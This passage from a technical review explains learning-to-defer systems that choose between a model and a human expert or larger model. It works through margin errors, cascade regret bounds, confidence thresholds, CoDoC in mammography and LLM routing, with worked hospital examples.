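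Because the margin is a difference between two probabilities, errors in both can add up. Suppose p(x) is 0.82 and a(x) is 0.80, but the system estimates them at 0.805 and 0.815. Each estimate is off by 0.015, and neither error alone would change the decision, but together they send the case to the expert. *Routing Should Pay for Itself* (2026) proves a more general result for routers, which choose among language models. If the estimated quality of every model is within ε of the truth, the router makes the right choice whenever the best model leads by more than 2ε. Errors in the same direction can cancel. If both probabilities in the example were overestimated by 0.05, the model would still keep the case.

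A more accurate estimate can therefore lead to a worse decision. In the same example, an estimate of 0.83 for the expert's accuracy is off by only 0.03 but wrongly sends the case to the expert, while an estimate of 0.60 is off by 0.20 and correctly keeps the case with the model. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) gives a similar construction for a router that either stops with the current model's answer or continues to another model. A prediction with a squared error of 0.04 leads to the wrong choice and loses 0.10 in utility, while a prediction with a larger error leads to the right one.

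The results of *JevCascade* (2026) are consistent with the idea that flips happen near ties, although the paper studies choices between labels, not between a model and an expert. Its models choose a label in one pass and choose again in a second, which can overturn the first choice only when the top two labels are close. The paper's method for predicting the second pass from the first made most of its errors on nearly tied items. Those errors had a correlation of 0.75 with the probability of the closest rival label, but only 0.14 with the number of labels.

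### How the spread of margins changes the cost

The same estimation error can cause almost no extra errors in one hospital and many in another, depending on how many cases lie near a tie. Consider 10,000 cases with margins spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2, so that half belong with the expert and half with the model. Suppose the system overestimates every margin by 0.02. It then wrongly defers the cases with true margins between −0.02 and 0, which make up 0.02/0.4 = 5% of the total. Their margins average 0.01 in size, so regret is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or five extra errors in the 10,000 cases.

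A bias of 0.10 flips the decision in 25% of cases, with an average margin of 0.05, and raises the error rate by 1.25 percentage points, or 125 extra errors. So a bias five times as large flips five times as many cases but adds 25 times as many errors, because it also flips cases where the choice matters more. In both examples, the general bound is four times the actual regret, because a constant bias flips cases on only one side of zero and their average margin is half the largest one.

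Suppose that 3,000 of 10,000 cases share p(x) = 0.82 and a(x) = 0.80, and that the other 7,000 have margins larger than 0.10 in absolute value. If the expert's accuracy on the 3,000 cases is estimated at 0.81, the model still handles them, but an estimate of 0.83 sends all 3,000 to the expert and adds 3,000 × 0.02 = 60 errors.

| Overestimate of expert accuracy | Evenly spread margins: cases moved | Extra errors | 3,000 identical margins: cases moved | Extra errors |
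|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 250 | about 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 750 | about 11 | 3,000 | 60 |
| 0.10 | 2,500 | 125 | 3,000 | 60 |

When margins are evenly spread, the harm grows gradually and a hospital might notice it before it becomes serious, but when 3,000 cases have the same margin, the harm arrives all at once and then stops growing. The direction of the error also matters in that second hospital, because underestimating the expert would leave the 3,000 cases with the model, which already decides them.

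If a system uses one accuracy figure for a whole category of images, many cases will have the same estimated margin. Sampling error alone can then flip the decision for all of them. For example, if the true accuracy is 0.80 and a hospital estimates it from 400 checked readings, the estimate will be 0.82 or higher about one time in six.

A bias in a language model router can push many of its decisions the same way. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (2026) reports that several families of routers persistently favor the strongest model. Replacing predicted costs with observed ones changed the routers' performance only slightly, so mistaken cost estimates do not explain most of this bias. The paper links the bias mainly to persistent differences in the scores that routers give to each model.

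Errors that vary from case to case can reduce accuracy as much without changing the expert's workload. Suppose the system overestimates a random half of the evenly spread margins by 0.02 and underestimates the other half by 0.02. It still assigns 5% of cases wrongly and loses 0.05 percentage points of accuracy, but as many cases move to the model as to the expert. A hospital that monitored only the number of deferred cases would miss these errors.

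### The low-noise condition

Theorists often assume that near-ties are rare. In ordinary classification, this is called a low-noise condition, because a case with two almost equally likely labels has an almost random label. Mao and colleagues extend the condition to deferral. They define a margin γ(x) as the gap between the best and second-best of all available actions, where each label and each expert is a separate action. Their condition is that, for some B > 0 and some α from 0 up to but not including 1,

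P(γ(x) ≤ t) ≤ B · t^(α/(1−α)) for every t > 0

At α = 0, the exponent is zero and the condition may rule out nothing. At α = 1/2, the share of cases with a margin of at most t can be no more than a constant multiple of t. As α approaches 1, small margins become very rare. If γ(x) equals |d(x)|, the evenly spread population satisfies the condition with B = 5 and α = 1/2, because the share of its cases with a margin of at most t is 5t.

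The two margins can differ. Suppose the model's two most likely labels have probabilities 0.48 and 0.47 and the expert's accuracy is 0.30. Then |d(x)| is 0.18, so the model should clearly answer, but γ(x) is only 0.01 because the two labels are nearly tied. γ(x) can also be small because two experts are about equally good. If a specialist is right with probability 0.88, a general radiologist with probability 0.87 and the model with probability 0.75, the case should clearly go to an expert, but it hardly matters which one.

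A wrong choice between two options loses exactly γ(x), the gap between them, but with more options it can lose much more. If a third radiologist in the last example were right only 60% of the time, sending the case there would lose 0.28, although γ(x) is 0.01. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2026) measures this effect in a system that chooses among strategies for discarding parts of an image before a language model processes it. Wrong choices on cases where the best two strategies were within 0.03 of each other accounted for 36.5% of total regret. The rest came from cases with larger gaps, where each wrong choice lost 0.363 in utility on average.

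Under the low-noise condition, a rule with low regret must also make few wrong assignments. Mao and colleagues prove that the share of cases a rule assigns differently from the optimal rule is at most c · regret^α, where c = B^(1−α)/α^α. For the evenly spread population, c is about 3.16, so with a regret of 0.05 percentage points, at most 7.1% of assignments are wrong, compared with the 5% in the example. Without the condition, low regret does not guarantee this limit. If almost every case were nearly tied, a rule could assign almost all of them wrongly and still have almost no regret.

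The low-noise condition also tightens the bound on regret after training. Developers train deferral systems with a surrogate loss, a smooth objective used in place of the error count. For many surrogate losses, the known bound on regret is roughly the square root of the excess surrogate loss, which is the amount by which the trained system's surrogate loss exceeds the lowest possible value. Mao and colleagues show that the low-noise condition raises the exponent from 1/2 to 1/(2 − α).

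For example, suppose the excess surrogate loss is 0.0001 and the general guarantee is exactly its square root. Regret is then at most 1 percentage point. With the evenly spread margins, the exponent is 2/3, and the limit falls to about 0.46 points. As α approaches 1, the guarantee becomes proportional to the excess surrogate loss. The improved guarantee holds only if the system can represent the optimal rule, and a small model may not be able to.

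Audibert and Tsybakov showed that plug-in rules, which estimate a probability and then compare it with a threshold, can learn very fast when near-ties are rare. This disproved a conjecture that such rules generally learn more slowly than classifiers trained to minimise errors directly. In one case they cover, the probability is a smooth function of a single measurement. A hundred times as much data then reduces the bound on regret by a factor of about 6 with no assumption about margins, and by a factor of about 40 if the share of near-ties shrinks in proportion to the margin. Their theorem is about two labels, but the steps that link estimation error to regret are the same for deferral.

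A hospital can't look up its values of B and α, because it doesn't know the true margins. The condition also offers little protection against an error larger than the smallest margin. If all 10,000 cases in the second population have margins of at least 0.02 in size, any estimate with an error below 0.02 leads to the right choice between model and expert in every case. The estimate of 0.83 for the expert's accuracy was off by 0.03, which changed the assignment of 3,000 cases.

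### Similar accuracy can hide different allocations

Mao and colleagues also trained deferral systems on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs in which the task is to name a digit. They simulated two experts. One was always right on the first 30% of digit classes and wrong on the rest, and the other was always right on the next 30%. They compared their new surrogate loss with an earlier loss of their own and one from Verma and colleagues.

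| Surrogate loss | System accuracy | Model keeps | Expert 1 gets | Expert 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and colleagues | 95.91% | 64.66% | 25.96% | 9.38% |
| Mao and colleagues, earlier | 95.78% | 78.93% | 10.09% | 10.98% |
| Mao and colleagues, new | 96.08% | 27.11% | 43.42% | 29.47% |

The system trained with the new loss is 0.30 percentage points more accurate than the one trained with the same researchers' earlier loss, but its model keeps only 27.11% of the images, compared with 78.93% for the earlier system. Out of 10,000 images, the new system sends at least 5,182 more to the experts and makes 30 fewer errors, which is about 173 extra consultations for each error avoided. The earlier system is therefore better if each consultation counts as more than roughly 0.006 errors.

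For many of these images, predicting and deferring were probably almost equally good. If a photograph clearly shows a digit that one of the experts always gets right, the model is almost certain to be right as well. However, the experiment does not isolate flips, because each loss trained a different classifier along with its deferral rule, and the systems may also differ in which images their models label correctly. Nobody knows the optimal assignment for each photograph either. The results show that two systems with similar accuracy can divide the work very differently, but not how many assignments were wrong or how much the wrong ones hurt performance.

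### Flips in a cascade

In a cascade of three or more models, a single case may involve several decisions, and each should compare stopping now with the best way of continuing. Suppose the expected loss, including the cost of every model used, is 0.20 for stopping with the first model, 0.19 with the second and 0.10 with the third. The first decision looks nearly tied if we compare the first model only with the second. But if the case would go on to the third, stopping at the first adds 0.10 to the expected loss.

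In *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026) study how training errors affect such a system. During training, each stage produces a deferral score between 0 and 1, which the surrogate loss treats as the probability of passing the case on. Once trained, the system passes the case on if the score is at least 0.5 and stops otherwise.

Rounding the score in this way can double a loss. Suppose stopping is optimal, passing the case on adds a loss of 1, and the score is 0.5. The training objective counts only half the loss, because it gives each action a probability of one half. The running system always passes the case on and incurs the whole loss. A cascade of T models has T − 1 such decisions, and the loss can double at each one. For K labels, Liu and colleagues prove that regret is at most 2^(T−1) · (K − 1) times the excess surrogate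 loss. Their examples with every score at 0.5 show that no smaller constant works for all cascades.

If every score is at least m away from 0.5, the factor of 2 for each decision falls to 2/(1 + 2m), which makes the constant smaller. The table gives the constants for two labels, along with those for a single-stage router, which chooses one of the T models directly.

| Number of models | Cascade, any scores | Cascade, scores at least 0.25 from 0.5 | Single-stage router |
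|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 5 | 16 | 3.2 | 5 |
| 10 | 512 | 13.3 | 10 |

These constants bound the worst case but do not predict the regret of a typical cascade. The bounds for cascades also assume that each stage has all the useful information from earlier stages.

The distance m measures how decisive the learned score is, not the size of the true margin. A system may output a score of 0.95 when the two options are almost equally good, or when stopping is much better. Pushing all the scores towards 0 and 1 would therefore lower the constant in the bound without making the decisions right, and wrong decisions would increase the excess surrogate loss that the constant multiplies.

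### What flips change besides accuracy

Regret measures only what the loss function includes, so under 0-1 loss it leaves out the radiologist's time. Moving 3,000 cases with a margin of −0.02 to the radiologist adds 60 errors, and if each reading takes two minutes, it also takes 100 hours of the radiologist's time. With the evenly spread margins, overestimating the expert by 0.02 adds only five errors but raises the number of deferred cases from 5,000 to 5,500. A department staffed for 5,000 readings would have to find time for 10% more.

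A flip also changes who is accountable for the answer. When a radiologist reads the image, one person makes the diagnosis and can explain it to the patient. When the model answers instead, responsibility may fall on the hospital that chose to use it or the company that sold it. Mou and colleagues warn that a system that estimates its expert to be less reliable will decide more cases itself, and that this can reduce human oversight if the model is wrong. They recommend that experts still be able to override it. In a near-tie, the expected number of errors barely depends on who answers, but a hospital may still prefer to have a person responsible.

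The small change in total errors can also hide different results for many patients. Suppose the model's and the radiologist's errors are independent within the group of 3,000. Moving the group to the radiologist then corrects about 432 misdiagnoses and introduces about 492 new ones. Total errors rise by only 60, but about 924 patients get a different result.

Even when it doesn't reduce accuracy, a flip can mean different care for similar patients. Two patients may have almost identical X-rays, one with a margin of −0.001 and the other 0.001. The model decides one case immediately, while the other patient waits for a radiologist, who may ask about symptoms and notice something the model was never trained to find. A routine update that slightly changes the estimates could reverse which patient is sent to the radiologist at their next visit.

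## When is the model's own confidence enough?

Many systems defer whenever the model's reported confidence falls below a threshold, such as 0.80, without estimating how accurate the expert is. This is Chow's rule with reported confidence in place of the true probability. It needs no record of the expert's past answers, so a hospital could add it to a commercial product without retraining the model. Whether it is optimal depends on how the expert's accuracy varies with the model's confidence.

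### When a threshold matches the optimal rule

Suppose reported confidence equals p(x) and the radiologist is right on 85% of images of every kind. The margin is then 0.85 − p(x), which is positive exactly when confidence is below 0.85, so the optimal rule is to defer below that threshold. If each consultation carries a penalty of 0.05, the optimal threshold falls to 0.80.

The model's confidence can also be enough when the radiologist's accuracy varies, as long as the margin falls as confidence rises. Suppose the images that are hard for the model are also somewhat harder for the radiologist, with a(x) = 0.5 + 0.4 · p(x). The margin is +0.14 at a confidence of 0.60, +0.02 at 0.80 and −0.04 at 0.90. It crosses zero at about 0.83, which is the best threshold.

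Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that a confidence threshold achieves the lowest possible error rate at every share of deferred cases if ranking cases by the model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the expert. A hospital that always uses the same threshold needs only a weaker condition, that the radiologist's margin over the model changes from positive to negative once as confidence rises. But suppose the margin is +0.05 at a confidence of 0.60, +0.20 at 0.70 and negative above 0.75. A threshold of 0.75 is optimal if the radiologist has time for every case below it. If time runs short and the hospital lowers the threshold to 0.65, the radiologist still reads the cases at 0.60 but not those at 0.70, where the margin is larger.

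The model doesn't have to be calibrated, as long as higher reported confidence always means a higher chance of being right. Overconfidence then only changes the best threshold. For example, suppose the model is right 70% of the time when it reports 0.90 and 85% of the time when it reports 0.97. A hospital that wants to defer whenever the chance of being right is below 85% can set the threshold at 0.97. It still needs some checked cases to find this threshold.

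### Two cases that no threshold can handle

| Case | p(x) | a(x) | d(x) | Optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hairline fracture | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 | Answer |
| Opacity, where the patient's history helps | 0.80 | 0.95 | +0.15 | Defer |

The model is less confident about the fracture than about the opacity, so any threshold high enough to defer the opacity also defers the fracture. With 100 cases of each kind, the expected numbers of errors are as follows.

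| Rule | Cases deferred | Errors in 200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.60 or less | None | 60 |
| Threshold between 0.60 and 0.80 | Fractures | 70 |
| Threshold above 0.80 | All | 55 |
| Optimal rule | Opacities | 45 |

If the radiologist has time for only half the cases, choosing them at random gives 57.5 errors on average, while choosing the ones the model is least confident about gives 70.

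In this example, the model's confidence is still enough to decide when to defer. A rule that defers at 0.80 and answers at 0.60 would be optimal, although it isn't a threshold rule. If the model reported 0.80 for both kinds of case, no rule based on confidence alone could separate them.

### Confidence in model cascades

By 2023, confidence thresholds had worked well in cascades even though they ignore the larger model's errors. Jitkrittum and colleagues set out to explain why. If the labels are clear and the larger model is almost always right, its accuracy is nearly constant across inputs, so a threshold is close to optimal. They also identified three settings in which thresholds should do badly and tested each.

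In one experiment, a small classifier trained on all of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, could defer to a larger one trained on every dog photograph and a varying share of the rest. When the larger model had seen all the photographs, using its confidence as well improved little on a threshold for the small model's confidence alone. When the larger model was a dog specialist, trained on only 4% or 2% of the other photographs, this threshold wrongly sent it many photographs without dogs. Comparing the two models' confidence was much more accurate, because the system then deferred mainly photographs of dogs.

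Noisy labels can also make a confidence threshold defer the wrong cases. If there are 100 classes and the labels of some are random, each model has about a 1% chance of being right on those classes. The margin between the models is roughly zero, but the small model's confidence is low, so a threshold defers these cases first, with almost no gain in accuracy from using the larger model. Jitkrittum and colleagues randomised the training labels of 10 or 25 classes out of 100 and found that thresholds lost accuracy over a wide range of deferral rates.

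In the last setting, some classes had 500 training images and others only 50, but all were equally common in the test data. The larger model did better on the rare classes than the small one, but deferring based on a threshold on the small model's confidence missed much of this advantage.

Comparing the two models' confidence requires running the larger model on every case. To avoid this, Jitkrittum and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the comparison from the first model's output, an approach the next section covers. Subtracting one model's confidence from the other's also makes calibration matter again, because the two may be on different scales. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) used this difference to divide questions between Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Rescaling the confidences beforehand improved accuracy on all the datasets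 tested.

In 2026, Soen and colleagues tested the same three settings on small medical images as well as ordinary photographs. On clean data, all the methods performed similarly. With a specialist expert on images of skin lesions, the threshold did extremely badly. A learned rule, in which a network predicts which of the two models would be right, did well there but failed with a specialist expert on images of tissue.

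### Estimating the expert at each score

A system can use only the model's output and still take the expert into account, but it has to estimate from past cases how accurate the model and the expert are at each score. The score might be a probability of disease, with the model answering "disease" above 0.5.

| Model's score | Images | Model is right | Radiologist is right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
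| 0 to 0.2 | 500 | 97% | 94% | Answer |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 200 | 65% | 85% | Defer |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 200 | 65% | 60% | Answer |
| 0.8 to 1 | 100 | 90% | 88% | Answer |

The model's confidence in its answer is between 0.5 and 0.8 in both middle groups, so a single confidence threshold can't separate them. The model alone makes 165 errors. Deferring both middle groups reduces the total to 135, and deferring only the images with scores from 0.2 to 0.5 reduces it to 125.

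One threshold for the answer "healthy" and another for "disease" would be enough here. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that, if risk changes steadily with confidence, one threshold per predicted class is optimal for a small language model that defers to a larger one.

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to medical imaging in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. Their system, CoDoC, uses the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis for each past case, but never the image. From these it calculates an "advantage function", which estimates how much deferring would help at each score. A weight sets the relative importance of sensitivity and specificity. CoDoC defers wherever the advantage is positive, usually in a middle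 band of scores.

A simpler method searches directly for the two edges of that band, but with few past cases, many pairs of edges fit the data equally well. CoDoC smooths its estimates, so the estimate for each score also draws on cases with similar scores. The two methods gave nearly identical results on large datasets, but CoDoC did better on a small American one with only 26 cancers to learn from.

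The largest test used past mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, where two people read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

With the last setting, the number of human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The paper's abstract reports 25% fewer false positives than the usual process, but the specificities in its results imply that false positives fell from 3.9% to 3.1% of healthy women, a drop of about a fifth.

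The score also contained some information about groups of patients. CoDoC had no access to patients' ages, yet it deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the model gave more false alarms than the human reader. This recovered much of the lost specificity, but CoDoC still did not outperform the reader in that group.

Dvijotham and colleagues also tested five commercial products that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using data from 23,954 people in Dhaka. CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of them, without a meaningful loss of sensitivity, but did not improve the two most accurate products. To find out whether any other rule based on the score could have helped, the researchers fitted up to ten separate bands directly to the test data. Even with this advantage, the result was barely better than the product alone. A radiologist may still read some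 of those X-rays better than the product does, but the score doesn't identify them.

All these results come from historical records. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, say that nobody had used CoDoC in a clinic and that developers would have to learn how clinicians behave when working with it.

### Separating right answers from wrong ones

A threshold can only help if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. The AUROC, a common measure of this, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones.

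In *System Switch*, Bailo (2026) measured how much the AUROC matters, using small, fast models that choose actions in the video game Doom. On 600 questions about what to do next, each model passed its least confident 30% of decisions to a slower reasoning model.

| Fast model | Accuracy alone | AUROC | Gain over deferring 30% at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 0.56 | 0.89 | +0.15 |
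| Laya, typed-decisions version | 0.59 | 0.77 | +0.05 |
| Kev 9B | 0.60 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| Strands Decider | 0.59 | 0.60 | −0.02 |

Across nine models, each tested with the answer options in two orders, the rank correlation between AUROC and the gain was 0.87. The most accurate models gained nothing, and the best-calibrated ones had middling AUROCs. Someone choosing a model for a system that defers should therefore not go by accuracy or calibration alone.

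The gain of 0.15 is somewhat overstated, because Bailo picked the model and the deferral rate on the same questions used to measure the gain. Picking them on separate games gave a gain of 0.13, or 0.08 with the options shuffled. Bailo also counted an answer as "right" simply if it agreed with a program following fixed rules.

Within a single type of situation, the confidence of Laya's base version did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.52). But its confidence was high in fights, where the model was right 98% of the time, and low when it should have headed for the exit, where it was always wrong. This was enough to make deferral useful because accuracy differed so much between types of situation.

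A high AUROC does not help if the expert is worse than the model. A model trained specifically for this game had an accuracy and an AUROC of 0.86, while the reasoning model acting as the expert had an accuracy of 0.69. Deferring the 30% of cases where the trained model was least confident lowered the combined accuracy to 0.84.

### Errors that the expert can correct

Confidence measures how difficult a case is for the model, but the margin depends on whether the expert finds the same cases difficult. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, point out that a larger language model helps most with questions of medium difficulty, because the smaller and larger models both answer the easy ones correctly and fail on the hardest.

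Suppose the small model is right on 98% of easy questions, 40% of medium ones and 5% of hard ones, and the larger model on 99%, 85% and 8%. The margins, or gains in accuracy from deferring, are 0.01, 0.45 and 0.03. If a call to the larger model is worthwhile only when the margin exceeds 0.05, the small model should defer only the medium questions. But any confidence threshold that defers those also defers the hard ones.

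Pishehvar and colleagues tested whether a small model's confidence can guide deferral to a larger one, using 250 mathematics word problems and Gemma models with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. They sampled ten answers to each problem from the small model and treated disagreement among them as low confidence. This measure had an AUROC of 0.871 for detecting the small model's errors, but only 0.734 for detecting errors that the larger model would correct. Using it to defer 56% of the problems still gave 52.8% accuracy, compared with 43.5% for deferring the same number at random and 48.4% for using the larger model every time.

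But sampling ten answers can cost more than it saves. If an answer from the larger model costs 12 times as much as one from the small model, this system costs as much per problem as 16.7 small-model answers, compared with 12 for always using the larger model. With five samples or fewer, some settings were cheaper than always using the larger model and at least as accurate.

*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) found that the usefulness of a model's confidence depends heavily on the task. The study tested three pairs of small and larger models in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu.

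| Task | AUROC for errors the larger model corrects | Gain over random when deferring half |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying topics | 0.705 | 2.5 to 5.6 points |
| Reading comprehension | 0.612 | 1.4 to 4.7 points |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 0.510 | −1.0 to 1.1 points |

On the knowledge and reasoning questions, the small models got 63% to 86% of their most confident fifth of answers wrong. Both models in a pair were wrong on about two thirds of all the questions. Deferral could still have helped, because a perfect choice of which half to defer would have raised accuracy from 20–25% to 33–36%. These models had at most 4 billion parameters, so larger ones may rank their answers better.

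Using one threshold for everyone can also divide the expert's time unevenly. In the same experiments, the share of deferred questions differed by up to 30 percentage points between languages. Deferring the same share in each language removed this gap and usually had little effect on overall accuracy.

A confidence threshold is even less useful for other language models. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found that small models' uncertainty as they chose each word was near zero for both right and wrong answers. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), on brain MRI scans, cites audits in which the average stated confidence on wrong answers was between 0.82 and 0.97.

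Training a model to report lower confidence when it is wrong can help. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a local model trained this way answered the questions it was confident about and sent the rest to a stronger model. Overall accuracy was 82.4% to 82.8%, compared with 82.6% when the stronger model answered everything. The developers chose the confidence threshold by limiting how often the local model would be wrong on a question that the stronger model would get right. They therefore relied on information about the stronger model, although the running system uses only the local model's confidence.

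### Uncertainty estimates and learned deferral

Learned deferral trains a system to choose between answering and deferring, while an uncertainty estimate can come from a model trained only to classify. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two learned deferral methods with five uncertainty methods, using 101,442 photographs of the retina. About 3% of the photographs showed glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve.

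Each method's score was the model's accuracy on the images it did not defer, with the glaucoma and non-glaucoma groups weighted equally. The comparison did not include ophthalmologists' answers, so it shows which methods find the model's errors. Those methods give the best deferral only if the ophthalmologist is about equally accurate on every image.

By this measure, three of the uncertainty estimates worked as intended: accuracy on the remaining images rose as the system deferred more. These included ordinary confidence, but the best was SWAG, which measures how much the answer varies across slightly different versions of the network. With MC Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, the model became less accurate on the images it kept. The learned methods helped at first but deteriorated once they deferred more than about 15% or 40% of images. One of them mostly deferred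 images with glaucoma, whether or not the model would have classified them correctly. That counts as a failure here, but it could be sensible if ophthalmologists were especially good at recognising the disease.

Wundram and Baumgartner then added blur or noise to the photographs. Blur made little difference to most methods. With noise, only SWAG and a Bayesian network, which learns a range of values for each of its weights, still behaved as intended. None of the models classified photographs from a camera that was new to them well enough for a test of deferral to be meaningful.

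With the uncertainty methods, small changes in the threshold sometimes made the deferral rate jump, even to the point of deferring every image. This happens when many images have almost the same score, just as a small error moved all 3,000 cases with the same margin in the previous section. A hospital can instead choose the share of images it wants to defer and set the threshold from recent ones, but if a new scanner then lowers the scores slightly, a large group of images could still cross the threshold at once.

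## How are the two probabilities learned, and where do the estimates go wrong?

A hospital can learn how accurate its radiologist is only by checking past readings against the right answers. Suppose the true accuracy on one kind of image is 0.80. An estimate from n checked readings has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), and about 95% of such estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. The hospital needs about 6,150 checked readings to get within 0.01 of the true accuracy 95% of the time. With 400 readings, the same margin is about 0.04.

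### How many readings are enough

The number of readings needed depends on the gap between the model's accuracy and the radiologist's. Even if the hospital knows the model's accuracy exactly, it can tell which of them is better only if its uncertainty about the radiologist's accuracy is smaller than that gap.

| Size of the margin | Checked readings needed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | about 60 |
| 0.05 | about 250 |
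| 0.02 | about 1,500 |
| 0.01 | about 6,150 |

Halving the margin between the two probabilities quadruples the number of checked readings needed. A hospital would need about 123,000 readings to tell which probability is higher for each of twenty kinds of image when the margin is 0.01, and each wrong choice between model and expert that it avoided would have added only 0.01 expected errors.

If the model and the radiologist have both read the same images, the hospital can estimate the difference in their accuracy directly, which may take fewer readings. Only the images on which exactly one of them is right affect the difference. If, out of 400 images, only the model is right on 4% and only the radiologist is right on 2%, the radiologist's accuracy minus the model's is estimated at −0.02, give or take 0.024. If the model's accuracy were 0.82, the radiologist's were 0.80, and their errors were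 independent, exactly one of them would be right on about 31% of images, and the uncertainty would rise to 0.054.

More readings do not help if the hospital groups easy images with hard ones. Thousands of checked fractures would give a precise estimate of 60%, which is wrong for both the obvious and the hairline breaks in the earlier example. A neural network can estimate the radiologist's accuracy on each image by learning from similar ones, but it may also treat two images as similar when the radiologist finds one much harder than the other.

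### Separate and joint training

The simplest way to get both estimates is to train two networks separately, one to label images and the other to predict from past readings whether the radiologist will be right. The system then compares their outputs. Joint training instead adjusts the model and the deferral rule together to minimise a loss for the whole system.

Joint training can help when the model is too small to do everything well. The radiologist from the first example is right on 95% of 500 effusion images and 60% of 200 fracture images. Suppose a small model can learn only one of two patterns.

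| Pattern the model learns | Accuracy on effusions | Accuracy on fractures | Right answers alone | Right answers with the best deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 55% | 585 | 595 |
| B | 60% | 85% | 470 | 645 |

Separate training picks pattern A because it gives more right answers when the model works alone. But the radiologist can already get 595 right without a model, so adding this one does not improve the system's accuracy. Joint training can pick pattern B, which is much less accurate alone but does well where the radiologist does poorly.

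Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, prove bounds on how much separate training can raise the error rate, compared with joint training, when there are two labels. They measure a model's capacity by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that models of that type can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, this number is three. If the classifier has VC dimension D, some combination of data and expert makes the separately trained system's error rate at least 1/(D + 1) higher than the jointly trained system's. This gap is at least 25 percentage points for lines in a plane, but the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.1 points if D is 999. They also prove that, for suitably chosen types of model, the gap is at most the deferral rule's VC dimension divided by the classifier's. So a large classifier paired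 with a simple deferral rule may lose very little from separate training.

Separate training has an advantage when few images come with a radiologist's answer. A hospital may have many images with a confirmed diagnosis but only a few hundred that a particular radiologist has read. A classifier trained separately can learn from all the diagnosed images, whereas joint training can use only those the radiologist has read. Charusaie and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who was perfect on five classes and guessed on the rest. Separate training was more accurate when the expert had answered for only a small share of the photographs. Training on all the labels before joint training helped, but the result was still less accurate than separate training when the expert's answers were scarce.

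A hospital can also choose which images to show the radiologist. Charusaie and colleagues propose keeping every model of the expert's errors that fits the answers so far, then asking about images on which these models disagree. With randomly chosen images, the number of answers needed to guarantee an error within ε of the optimum grows roughly as 1/ε², so cutting ε by a factor of ten takes about a hundred times as many. With their method, it grows only slightly faster than log(1/ε). This result assumes that the expert's errors are perfectly predictable from the image and that some classifier and deferral rule together make no errors at all. A radiologist who uses the patient's history would violate the first assumption.

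### The softmax surrogate loss

Developers cannot easily train a network on the error count, because a tiny change in the network's weights usually leaves the count the same and so doesn't show which way to adjust them. Mozannar and Sontag replaced the count with a surrogate loss that treats deferral as one more label. For K labels, the network produces K + 1 scores, and the softmax function turns them into positive outputs that add up to 1. Let s_k be the output for label k and s_D the output for deferral. For a training image with label y and expert answer m, the loss is

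−log s_y − 1{m = y} · log s_D

Raising the output for the right label lowers the first term. Raising the deferral output lowers the second, which counts only if the expert was right. If η_k is the true probability of label k given x, the average loss for an image x is

−(η_1 · log s_1 + … + η_K · log s_K) − a · log s_D

The weights η_1, …, η_K and a add up to 1 + a, but the outputs have to add up to 1. The average loss is lowest when the outputs are proportional to the weights:

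s_k = η_k / (1 + a) and s_D = a / (1 + a)

Dividing everything by 1 + a(x) leaves the order unchanged, so deferral has the largest output exactly when a(x) is greater than p(x). For image A in the earlier table, with label probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 and an expert accuracy of 0.76, the best outputs are 0.284, 0.170 and 0.114 for the labels and 0.432 for deferral, so the system correctly defers.

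### A smaller margin and a larger error

The outputs are in the right order, but the gap between the two largest is d/(1 + a) rather than the full margin d. If the expert is almost always right, the gap is only about half the margin. With p = 0.82 and a = 0.80, the margin is −0.02 and the gap is about −0.011. At this value of a, errors of up to 0.01 in each output can make the network wrongly assign cases with margins of up to 0.036. With errors of the same size in direct estimates of p and a, the limit is 0.02.

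The shrinkage can do harm because a real network makes errors, from overconfidence or too little capacity, that need not shrink along with the margin. Without those errors, the shrinkage would be harmless. Suppose the training data contained 100 identical images, and the radiologist read 80 of them correctly. If 82 of the images showed an effusion, the outputs with the lowest loss would be 82/180 for "effusion" and 80/180 for deferral, and comparing them gives the same answer as comparing 82 with 80.

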